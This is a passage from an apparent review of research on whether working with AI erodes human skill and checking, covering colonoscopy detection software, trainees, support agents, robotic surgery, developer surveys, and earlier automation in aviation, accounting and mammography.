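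The doctors' short exposure to AI makes this more plausible than a loss of skill. The 19 Polish doctors did 734 examinations with AI in the period studied, or about 39 each. They had also used it for some of the first 100 examinations at each clinic. That is very little compared with the 2,000 or more colonoscopies each had done before. They also kept practising without AI, in almost half of their diagnostic examinations in the later period.

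The researchers' explanation is mostly about effort. They suppose that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. Osmani also suggested that the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost a skill. This would be closer to a fall in checking than to deskilling, even though "deskilling" is in the study's title.

Two experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite offer some support. In Troya and colleagues' experiment, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when CADe was on. In the other, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. But neither experiment shows that the change persists once people know they are working alone, as Zhou points out about the eye-tracking study. This matters here because the Polish doctors could see whether the software was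 on.

Lower effort on days without AI also doesn't explain why the Polish doctors did relatively poorly on days with it. For effort to be the explanation, they would have to have become less thorough on both. The time a doctor spends withdrawing the camera would help to test this, but the Polish study didn't have that information. In Norway, both groups took longer to withdraw the camera when CADe was on, so there was no sign that it made them rush. But they may have spent the extra time examining the boxes, and many examinations had no usable withdrawal time because the doctor had removed a polyp or taken a sample.

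Researchers could separate skill from effort by having doctors look for polyps in recorded colonoscopies before they start using AI and again after several months with it. The recordings would be equally difficult both times, and each doctor would earn a reward for finding every polyp. If a doctor did as well as before on the recordings but found fewer adenomas in the clinic, she would still have the skill but not be using it fully. If she did worse on the recordings even when trying her hardest, she would have lost some skill. A second group of doctors who never used AI would show how much scores change without it.

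The recordings would test only whether she recognises what is on the screen. To test how well she exposes the lining, a second endoscopist could examine some of her patients straight afterwards and count the polyps she had missed. This would also solve the problem of changing patients, because researchers would know what share of each patient's polyps she had found.

The speed of recovery would be another clue, since attention can return faster than lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues could run a first test with their records by comparing each doctor's earliest examinations after CADe was removed with her later ones. A brief dip would support their idea of a temporary effect. Their published results could have hidden such a dip because they combine the whole phase.

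## Trainees who learned with AI at work

The experienced doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned to find polyps long before software could mark them on the screen. Many doctors now train with this software from the start. If this causes never-skilling, meaning that they never develop the skill themselves, they should find fewer polyps than conventionally trained colleagues when working without AI.

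### Six endoscopists in Kraków

Orzeszko and colleagues found the reverse. They compared six doctors at one centre in Kraków, three who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did without AI after training.

| | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
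|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma (ADR) | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Found at least one sessile lesion, a flatter growth | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Found at least one advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Median time withdrawing the camera | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's false alarms may have helped. Each box made the trainee stop and decide whether there was a polyp, which may have got them into the habit of inspecting the lining closely. In that case, checking the AI's suggestions was good practice. The longer withdrawal times fit this explanation, but 38% of withdrawal times were missing. The recorded times also included time spent removing polyps, so doctors who found more polyps would have taken longer anyway.

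The study is weaker than its 6,000 patients make it seem. It measures fairly precisely how well each of the six doctors performed, but it can't show why, because each doctor trained in only one way. New endoscopists' results vary widely whatever their training, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%.

Even if training with CADe made no difference, there would be a one in 20 chance that the CADe group contained the three best doctors, because there are 20 ways to choose three doctors from six. More patients per doctor wouldn't change that. If doctors' true ADRs have a standard deviation of five points, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by as much as the Kraków groups more than one time in five. If 60 doctors had done 100 colonoscopies each, the total would still be 6,000, but a gap this large would arise by chance less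 than one time in 100. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the gap, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is too narrow because it doesn't account for these differences between doctors.

The groups may also have differed in ways other than their use of CADe. Several mentors taught the six doctors, and trainees tend to find more adenomas when their mentor is good at finding them. The paper doesn't explain why only some trainees had CADe, or report how many adenomas each found during training. It leaves out any colonoscopies the doctors did with CADe after qualifying, so they may still have been using it on other days.

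In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, the less experienced endoscopists showed no clear lasting gain, but they had done only about 93 colonoscopies each with computer-aided detection (CADe).

Most other research on trainees measures how they perform while the software is on. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, pooled five randomised trials covering 3,158 patients and found that computer-aided detection raised the adenoma detection rate by about seven percentage points. They caution that this doesn't show that training with the software makes endoscopists more competent when they work independently.

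At an Austrian hospital, trainees using computer-aided detection (CADe) had an adenoma detection rate of 42.9%, compared with 21.5% for trainees in earlier years without it. The higher figure comes from only about 50 colonoscopies. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI might let trainees work without constant direct supervision early in their training. That could be a mistake if they perform well only with the AI, since a supervisor is one of the few people who could notice what they miss without it.

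### Support agents when the AI was down

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered questions by text chat, mostly about matters such as payroll, taxes and account access. During the study, many of them got an AI tool that suggested replies, which they could use or ignore. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Software failures let the researchers test how agents performed without it.

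New agents gained the most. After two months, those who had the AI from their first day were resolving 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond avoid calling this a learning curve, because an agent who learned nothing and just sent the AI's replies might have improved as fast.

The tool sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed it, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Agents who had only been copying the AI should have returned to their old speed during these outages, or become even slower.

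When the AI tool was down, agents' chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before they had it. When it was working, chats were 10% to 15% shorter, and this gain appeared as soon as agents started using it. During outages, agents were barely faster one month after getting the tool but clearly faster after three months, which suggests that they had learned something they could use on their own.

Agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely in their first month with it got faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. Experience alone is unlikely to explain this, since both groups gained experience over time. But the agents chose how closely to follow the AI, and those who followed it may have been keener to improve.

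The outage figures are also noisy. Outages were rare and didn't occur at random, so they probably coincided with different kinds of chats, which would explain why agents appear faster without the AI than with it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether agents solved the customer's problem in these chats, and a chat can be short because the agent gave up. The results are good evidence that these agents didn't become helpless without AI, but weaker evidence of how much they had learned.

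The job was well suited to learning from an AI. An agent who tries a suggested reply soon sees how the customer responds, whereas an emergency physician who accepts a suggested diagnosis may never find out whether it was right. The agents had also received little useful teaching before. Managers reviewed a few of their chats each week and often just told them to work faster, without explaining how. An AI tool might help a trainee with a good mentor much less.

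The most skilled agents resolved no more problems per hour with the AI, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Yet they followed its suggestions more often over time, and this increase was about as fast as for other agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that these agents may have relied on the AI too much because an adequate reply was already on the screen. This reliance could be habituation or a deliberate choice to save effort.

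*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a randomised experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Customer ratings rose most for agents who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. The paper leaves the effects on long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

### Surgical trainees and the robot

The support agents still handled every chat themselves, but many surgical trainees in American hospitals lost their hands-on practice when the hospitals began using robots. Matt Beane, who studies how people work with robots, observed operations at five hospitals over two years and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 others. The robot he studied, the da Vinci, has four arms that a surgeon controls from a console, and it is not an AI system.

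In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands inside the patient, so residents (doctors training in a specialty) get to practise. *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) explains that a surgeon with a robot didn't need this help. Residents stood at the bedside removing smoke and fluid, or sat at a second console waiting for a turn. Beane's earlier Robohub article, *Beyond safety* (2015), reports that residents at the sites he studied spent ten to twenty times less time operating in robotic surgery than in open surgery.

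Senior surgeons had good reasons to keep the controls, since they were responsible for the patient and could work faster. Beane describes an expert removing lymph nodes in ten minutes and a resident struggling for 40 to do the same. When residents did get a turn, surgeons often corrected them in front of everyone and took the controls back. Residents could then only watch, and one senior surgeon told Beane that watching isn't enough to make someone a surgeon.

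All the residents were legally allowed to perform robotic surgery when they finished training, but only a minority had learned to do it well. *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane's academic paper on this research, describes how that minority learned. They specialised in robotics early and got less general training as a result. They rehearsed outside the operating theatre, for instance on simulators and by watching recorded operations. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, against the usual rules. Because these residents could already operate, surgeons then gave them more time at the console, which left even less time for the others.

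Beane's evidence comes from observation and interviews, mostly in urology. Residents were also getting less practice for other reasons, including a cut in their working week from 120 hours to 80. But more recent records suggest that the problem has lasted.

*Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) used data from the robot to measure who did the work in 59 lung operations in 2022 and 2023. Every operation had a second console for a trainee. Senior trainees accounted for 23% of the time the instruments were in use, and junior trainees for 2%. By this measure, a senior trainee did more than half of the work in only six of 42 operations.

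These figures come from one hospital and include no comparison with open surgery. Half of the eight senior trainees were visiting from another specialty, so surgeons may have trusted them with less of the operation. Guo and colleagues found no significant link between how much a trainee did and how long the operation took, although a sample this small could easily miss one.

AI could have the same effect wherever it lets an expert finish a job without a junior's help. A senior lawyer who once needed a junior to summarise contracts can have an AI agent do it, and then has to set aside work specifically to teach the junior. CADe doesn't replace a trainee, because someone still has to guide the camera and remove the polyps.

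### Juniors who are never hired

A senior lawyer who no longer needs a junior's help may not hire one. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three.

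Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was at 89% of its earlier level, compared with 110% in the others. It was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complements workers. We would expect this pattern if AI were taking over the entry-level work that used to pay for training, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen stress that their figures don't establish cause.

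Education might explain much of the gap. In firms with records going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. After the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to nine points. It was eight points after they also accounted for interest rates and working from home, and both smaller figures could be due to chance. However, AI may affect graduates the most because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. Adjusting for education would then hide part of AI's effect.

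There are other reasons for doubt. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had followed different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys.

Research on workers of all ages has found less effect on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen cite a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag as evidence that employment has not declined widely in AI-exposed jobs. In their own records, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. These findings are consistent with the gap among young people, who make up less than a tenth of the workers in the records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) attribute some of the wider disagreement about AI and jobs to how little evidence exists on the early effects of new technologies.

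Payroll records also don't measure what anyone has learned. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, so many who missed out on an exposed job may be learning different skills elsewhere. But a profession that hires fewer juniors must turn a larger share of them into experts to end up with the same number. If it used to hire 100 juniors a year, and 60 of them eventually became good enough to check AI output reliably, then 74% would have to reach that standard once it hired only 81. AI could help raise that share if it teaches well, and the profession may need fewer experts than before.

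### When AI teaches and when it displaces practice

The Kraków trainees and the support agents kept doing the central part of their job, with advice from the technology, but a senior surgeon took over most of that work from the surgical residents. In the randomised trials of learning, people tended to do worst when they could have a chatbot complete the exercise for them. So the main danger for trainees may be losing the chance to do the work and be corrected, rather than AI itself.

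With CADe, which effect is stronger could depend on whether a trainee searches the lining before a box appears. If she does, a box around a polyp she overlooked gives her an immediate correction. If she waits for the boxes, she gets little practice at searching. Orzeszko and colleagues' records don't show how the three doctors used the software.

This evidence covers only the start of a career. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had very little data on support agents more than five months after they got the AI. The Kraków records span just over three years and follow each doctor only through their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies. Both studies measured how well people did the job without AI, but neither tested whether people who had learned with AI could recognise its mistakes.

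## Surveys and interviews: what users say about their checking and skills

Researchers can also ask people how they check AI output and whether they feel their skills slipping. Software developers with the longest careers say they read AI-written code the most carefully, so developers' answers don't suggest a simple decline in checking.

### Long careers and careful reading

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants, most of them software engineers. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. People with more years of programming experience tended to read more carefully, but the correlation was modest (0.27), and the difference appeared only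 after about eight years.

| Years of programming | People | Read every line |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 | 72 | 11% |
| 8 to 15 | 26 | 50% |
| More than 15 | 15 | 53% |

These figures are compatible with the code-review records, in which people approved more of AI agents' work as they reviewed more of it, since years in a profession don't show how long someone has used AI. Half of the people in the survey had used AI assistants for a year or less, so a programmer with 20 years of experience could be as new to the tools as a graduate.

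To detect a fall in checking, researchers would have to question the same people twice. Suppose a senior developer reads 80% of the code when she first gets an AI assistant, and a junior reads 30%. A year later they read 60% and 15%. A survey taken only then would show the senior reading four times as much as the junior, but not that both had cut back. Comparing new AI users with long-standing ones wouldn't be enough either, because early adopters may always have checked differently.

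In the survey, only 13% of developers with four to seven years' experience read every line, though most of them started before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This gives little support to the idea that learning to program before AI made people careful readers for life. Senior developers may read more because their job includes reviewing other people's code, or because they are responsible for the result.

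Among scientists who write code for their research, however, experienced programmers mentioned much the same checks as beginners, and about as many. O'Brien and colleagues asked the scientists to describe one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. Of 506 usable accounts, 53% mentioned running the code, 19% reading it, 3% automated tests and 2% asking another person.

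The wording of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. Latif and colleagues asked about general habits, and senior developers may feel they ought to say they read everything. The scientists wrote freely about a single task and may have left out checks that seemed too ordinary to mention.

### Trust in the tool and in oneself

O'Brien and colleagues took their questions about confidence from a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which 319 knowledge workers described tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to say they had thought critically while using it, while those who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to say they had. General trust in AI made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for confidence about the particular task.

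Users who trusted AI mostly with tasks it does well would give similar answers. The researchers didn't measure whether the AI was right, so they couldn't tell sensible trust from misplaced trust. They also counted many activities as critical thinking, from setting a goal to adjusting the tone of an email, so less critical thinking doesn't always mean less checking. Because they questioned each person only once, the results don't show that anyone's scrutiny faded as their trust grew.

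Scientists with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves on the task they described, while more experienced programmers trusted themselves more. If the pattern among knowledge workers held for scientists, the less experienced ones should have checked less. Their accounts don't show that, though it is hard to tell from a list of checks how thorough each one was.

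### What researchers check, and when

How the scientists checked the AI's work depended heavily on the task. When it had helped with a chart, they mentioned looking at the result in 56 of 100 accounts, and one person wrote of charting code, "I probably accept it immediately". When it had helped fix a bug, they mentioned only running the code in 31 of 88 accounts, typically to see whether the error had gone away. They were more thorough with mathematical and scientific computing, describing at least two checks in 34 of 59 accounts, such as working out a value by hand or comparing the output with published results.

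This is partly sensible, since a chart with the wrong labels is easy to spot. But a chart can look right when the data behind it are wrong, and code can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. One scientist also admitted to reading less as they spent longer on a piece of code and it grew more complicated, although mistakes are easier to miss in complicated code. This happened within a single project, so fatigue or time pressure could explain it as well as growing trust could.

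Checks can also be hard to carry out. For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) held 14 interviews with biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue, then watched ten biologists analyse their own data with Claude Science, an AI agent made by Anthropic. An early step in these analyses is to mark each cell's boundary. Later steps measure and classify the cells within those boundaries, so the biologists compare the boundaries with the original image before relying on any later results.

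All ten biologists inspected images to check the agent's work and used their knowledge of the tissue to interpret them. They often wanted to explore the image themselves, but the agent produced only fixed pictures. Four switched to napari, a separate image viewer, 17 times in total. One got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Eight also had trouble following what the agent was doing while it ran.

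Some of these biologists might reasonably skip a 24-minute check in a busy month, and a better viewer might do more to get them checking again than a reminder to be careful. The sessions took place soon after the agent's first release, with researchers watching, so they can't show what the biologists would check after a year of using it alone.

### Confidence over six months

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, came closer to measuring change over time by surveying students and academic staff at a German institute of technology three times in about six months. Each time, they asked whether people felt able to solve problems on their own and to check whether a solution was correct. Over that period, the share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%.

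| Felt able to | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve difficult problems | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Check solutions to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Solve complex problems | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| Check solutions to complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |

Confidence in solving problems fell from each survey to the next, while confidence in checking rose before it fell. This could be because people first overestimated how well they could supervise AI and then lost confidence in their own skills, but the evidence is very weak. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people joined as others dropped out. The fall from 86% to 68% amounts to about four people in the last survey. Students, who may be less sure of themselves than staff, made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the last. The researchers ran no significance tests and had no comparison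 group without AI.

Even a real fall in confidence might not mean a loss of skill. Someone who has been misled by a few plausible wrong answers may have learned how hard such answers are to detect, and may be less confident because she now judges her own ability more accurately.

### Whose skills do doctors worry about?

In June 2026, Lenharo reported that 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*, for which Ipsos surveyed 203 physicians and 152 nurses that March. But the report gives the question as "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which doesn't specify whose skills.

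According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026), the report defines deskilling as over-reliance on AI tools that reduces skills and the ability to identify inaccuracies. Of the 254 patients polled, 68% were also concerned about deskilling. They were presumably not worried about their own clinical skills, so the 77% figure is better read as concern about the medical profession. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference that the report names as a place to verify AI output.

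The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked physicians how concerned they were that AI would lead to a loss of skills. Of the 1,163 who answered, 70% chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale for current medical students and residents, 40% for their colleagues and 28% for themselves. The share of American physicians who seriously fear losing their own skills therefore seems closer to 28% than to 77%.

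Latif and colleagues found a similar gap among developers. About 28% felt their own skills were eroding, while 45% worried that juniors who relied heavily on AI would end up with a fragile understanding of code.

Physicians and developers may be right to worry more about beginners, who haven't yet built the skills their seniors have. That doesn't explain why physicians worry more about their colleagues than about themselves. Physicians are one another's colleagues, so if everyone judged the risk accurately, the two figures should be similar in a representative sample. Some physicians probably underestimate their own risk. But a physician might also answer "concerned" because she is thinking of one or two colleagues, even if she doesn't think most are at risk.

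These are senior physicians' opinions of trainees, who might see the matter differently. The closest group to trainees in the survey is physicians with less than ten years in practice. Of these, 35% were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21% of physicians with more than 30 years in practice. The younger group may be more concerned because they have longer careers with AI ahead of them, or because they are more aware of the debate.

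### Why people may miss their own decline

Surveys are a weak measure of skill because a person needs some of the skill to notice that it is fading. If the emergency physician has forgotten that swollen ankles point to heart failure, she can see them without realizing she has missed anything. The AI may keep her results as good as before, so she gets no warning while she uses it, and she may not notice the loss even when she works without it.

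People's confidence in their checking is also a poor guide to how they check. In the Wolters Kluwer poll, 73% of clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source, but nobody tested whether they could. Among the scientists O'Brien and colleagues studied, such confidence correlated with trust in the AI (0.33) but hardly at all with the number of checks they described (0.05). If trusting a tool makes people more confident that they can check it, their confidence could grow even as they check less.

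Hümmer and colleagues compared confidence with results on four mathematics problems. In the last survey, 94% of the ChatGPT users who were asked thought their answer to the hardest problem was correct, but only 48% of all participants got it right. The true gap may be smaller, because the second figure includes people who had not used ChatGPT.

Latif and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They watched 14 developers, recruited separately from the survey, build a small application with AI, and midway through asked each one to explain, fix or change part of it. Developers who had written the relevant code went straight to the right file, and so did two whose teams' instructions had made the AI follow a familiar structure. Three couldn't find the code at all. Developers' understanding depended less on their job title than on what they had written or deliberately read.

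One survey respondent had a similar experience at work. A colleague reviewing their AI-written code asked why it was structured that way, and the respondent couldn't answer. Such questions can reveal that a developer doesn't understand their code, even when it works. However, these developers' failure to understand a particular piece of code doesn't show that they had lost a skill.

People do sometimes notice when they understand or learn less with AI. In the same survey, 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they then didn't understand, and the developers who learned Trio with AI reported learning less than those without it. Nobody seems to have tested whether professionals notice a decline in their own skills after months of using AI. Researchers would need to ask people to predict their unaided scores before and after that period, then compare the predictions with the actual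 scores. Without such a test, the level of fear about skill loss in a survey, whether low or high, is weak evidence of whether skills are declining.

### Reasons and checks that logs leave out

Surveys and interviews are better than usage logs at revealing why people accept an output. One developer whom Latif and colleagues observed accepted code he doubted because he had already paid for the tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies often charge, and didn't want to waste them. He planned to fix any bugs later. Another developer merged a change after only skimming it because the AI had summarised it so confidently. A usage log would record both decisions as approvals, although the first developer distrusted the code and the second trusted it too readily. A warning about errors might help the second developer more than the first, who already expected them.

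Interviews and observation can also reveal checks that happen outside the AI tool. One of the biologists wanted to stop the agent because it was still running and she couldn't tell what it was doing. She looked through its files and logs, then opened the data in napari and concluded that the agent had correctly removed the background signal from her image. The agent's session record could easily have left out the napari check, and a researcher relying on that record might have concluded that she had accepted the result without looking.

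## Earlier automation: pilots, accountants and image readers

Few studies of AI at work have followed anyone for more than a year or two. Airline pilots, by contrast, had flown with computers for most of their careers before researchers tested what they could still do without them. One group of accountants relied on the same program for years before their firm removed it, and radiologists used an older form of image-reading software in millions of examinations.

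### What airline pilots could still do by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, of which about 13,000 (73%) were in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and works out when to turn, climb or descend. That is far more exposure to automation than the Polish endoscopists had to AI.

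The pilots flew a simulator through an arrival, a landing approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. They repeated these with less and less automation, until they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls. Most had never flown to the airport the researchers chose. A copilot working for the researchers carried out the pilots' instructions but didn't point out their mistakes.

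The pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all these aids off. During the arrival, they strayed from their course once in 48 assignments. They had the most trouble with speed during the missed approach, when a lot happens quickly. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets without the aids, compared with two of 32 with the flight director.

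The pilots did worse at the thinking that flying requires. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
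| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the equipment. They made mistakes when they didn't recheck the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four read out an instruction to descend but didn't descend. Only one pilot finished the exercise without a significant error.

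The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments or systems fail. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many didn't follow this up. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the third failure made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to trigger the stall warning, and half triggered it at least four times.

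We can't tell from this how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers or tested similar pilots who flew without automation. Some would probably have made these mistakes anyway. Better evidence of forgetting comes from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point. The researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. The same skills were fragile in both studies, though four months without flying differs from years of supervising a computer.

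Airline pilots are supposed to follow what the flight management computer is doing, which should keep their navigation skills in practice. To find out whether they did, Casner and colleagues asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the route. If so, checking the computer's work had maintained the other pilots' skills. But with 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and one day in a simulator can't show how closely someone has paid attention over a career.

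### An accident and its official causes

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot at the controls was an experienced captain still training on the 777. The aircraft was too high, so he selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster, but the aircraft started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. He did not realise that this stopped the automatic throttle from controlling the speed.

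None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that the throttle had changed mode. The aircraft reached the right approach speed at 500 feet and kept slowing down. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet, but didn't try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) includes the crew's "inadequate monitoring of airspeed" in the probable cause of the crash. The investigators concluded that the poor monitoring "resulted from expectancy, increased workload, fatigue, and automation reliance".

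That fits the attention account of complacency. The crew believed the automatic throttle was controlling the speed, and they were busy with a checklist, a late landing clearance and a steep descent. According to William Bramble, one of the investigators, the pilot who was supposed to be monitoring took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot at the controls took at least 24 (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*).

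The findings on manual skill are less clear. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and the NTSB concluded that if the pilot had done more hand-flying in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides describe him as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". Bramble said that the mental part of such skills can fade without practice.

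But the NTSB didn't establish that this pilot had lost skills he once had. He had never flown this kind of approach in a 777 outside a simulator, and he misunderstood the automatic throttle, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The accident is good evidence that relying on automation can make a busy crew more likely to miss something vital, but much weaker evidence of deskilling. We also can't tell from a single crash how many others automation has prevented.

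### Accountants who lost one difficult task

The closest parallel to office work with AI comes from an accounting and IT firm in Finland. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and developed it further in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

Part of the accountants' job was to report how clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost value over time. In Finland, a company can record different amounts of depreciation in its accounts and its tax return, and someone has to track the difference from year to year. The firm bought a program that did the calculations, filled in the tax forms and drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The program's maker updated it whenever the law changed.

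In 2015, the firm's managers removed the program to simplify their computer systems. The replacement didn't automate this task, and the accountants couldn't fully explain what they needed because they didn't know everything the old program had done. Nobody took over one of the old program's jobs, allocating the depreciation differences, and the mistake was discovered only when balance sheets stopped matching and clients and the tax office asked why. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's maker to correct the figures.

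The 2018 paper gives the period of use as over a decade, but the more detailed history in the later paper runs from 2008 to 2015, or seven years. The accountants struggled with one specialised task that is notoriously complicated in Finland, but they hadn't forgotten how to do accounting in general. One of them had never done the task by hand before the program arrived, so hers was a case of never-skilling rather than of losing a skill.

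### Reliance, complacency and lost awareness

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a cycle. People can ease a burdensome task by getting good at it, which takes time, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately.

1. The accountants handed the task over, and it stopped being a burden.
2. The reports seemed flawless. Questions from the tax office, which had once been routine, almost ceased, and the accountants came to assume that all was well.
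3. They stopped following how the program reached its figures, took less interest in changes to tax law, and submitted reports without examining them.
4. Their knowledge faded, so the task would have been harder than ever to do by hand.

The firm's managers went through a similar cycle. One accountant, the designated expert, attended outside courses and was supposed to teach the others. But as long as the reports were correct, the managers saw no reason to make the others attend training or to test what they knew. One accountant remembered tuning out of the internal sessions because the rules were already "thought out behind the software". The designated expert left soon after the firm dropped the software, and the firm lost much of its remaining knowledge.

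Unlike the paralegal in the earlier example, these accountants had some outside evidence that their tool was reliable, because the tax office was looking at the reports. Their trust in the tool's figures may have been close to calibrated reliance, but they still lost the skill. Users can lose the practice that checking gave them even when they are right to stop checking for errors.

The accountants worked backwards from old reports, studied the tax rules and took newly compulsory courses. By mid-2017 they were clearly recovering the skills they had lost.

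All this comes from interviews in which people looked back over several years. Only four of them had experienced the loss themselves, and nobody tested their skills. They also wanted the automation back, which may have coloured how they described the work without it. The missing allocations are firmer evidence because they showed up in the accounts, but the cycle remains a plausible reconstruction from a single firm.

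### Older software for reading mammograms

American radiologists began using computer-aided detection for mammograms in the late 1990s. The software marked suspicious spots, and radiologists were meant to read the image themselves before looking at the marks.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) analysed about 429,000 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of women without cancer before adoption and 87.2% after, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Radiologists found 80.4% of cancers before and 84.0% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

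A larger study of newer, digital mammograms found no benefit either. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman and colleagues examined about 626,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

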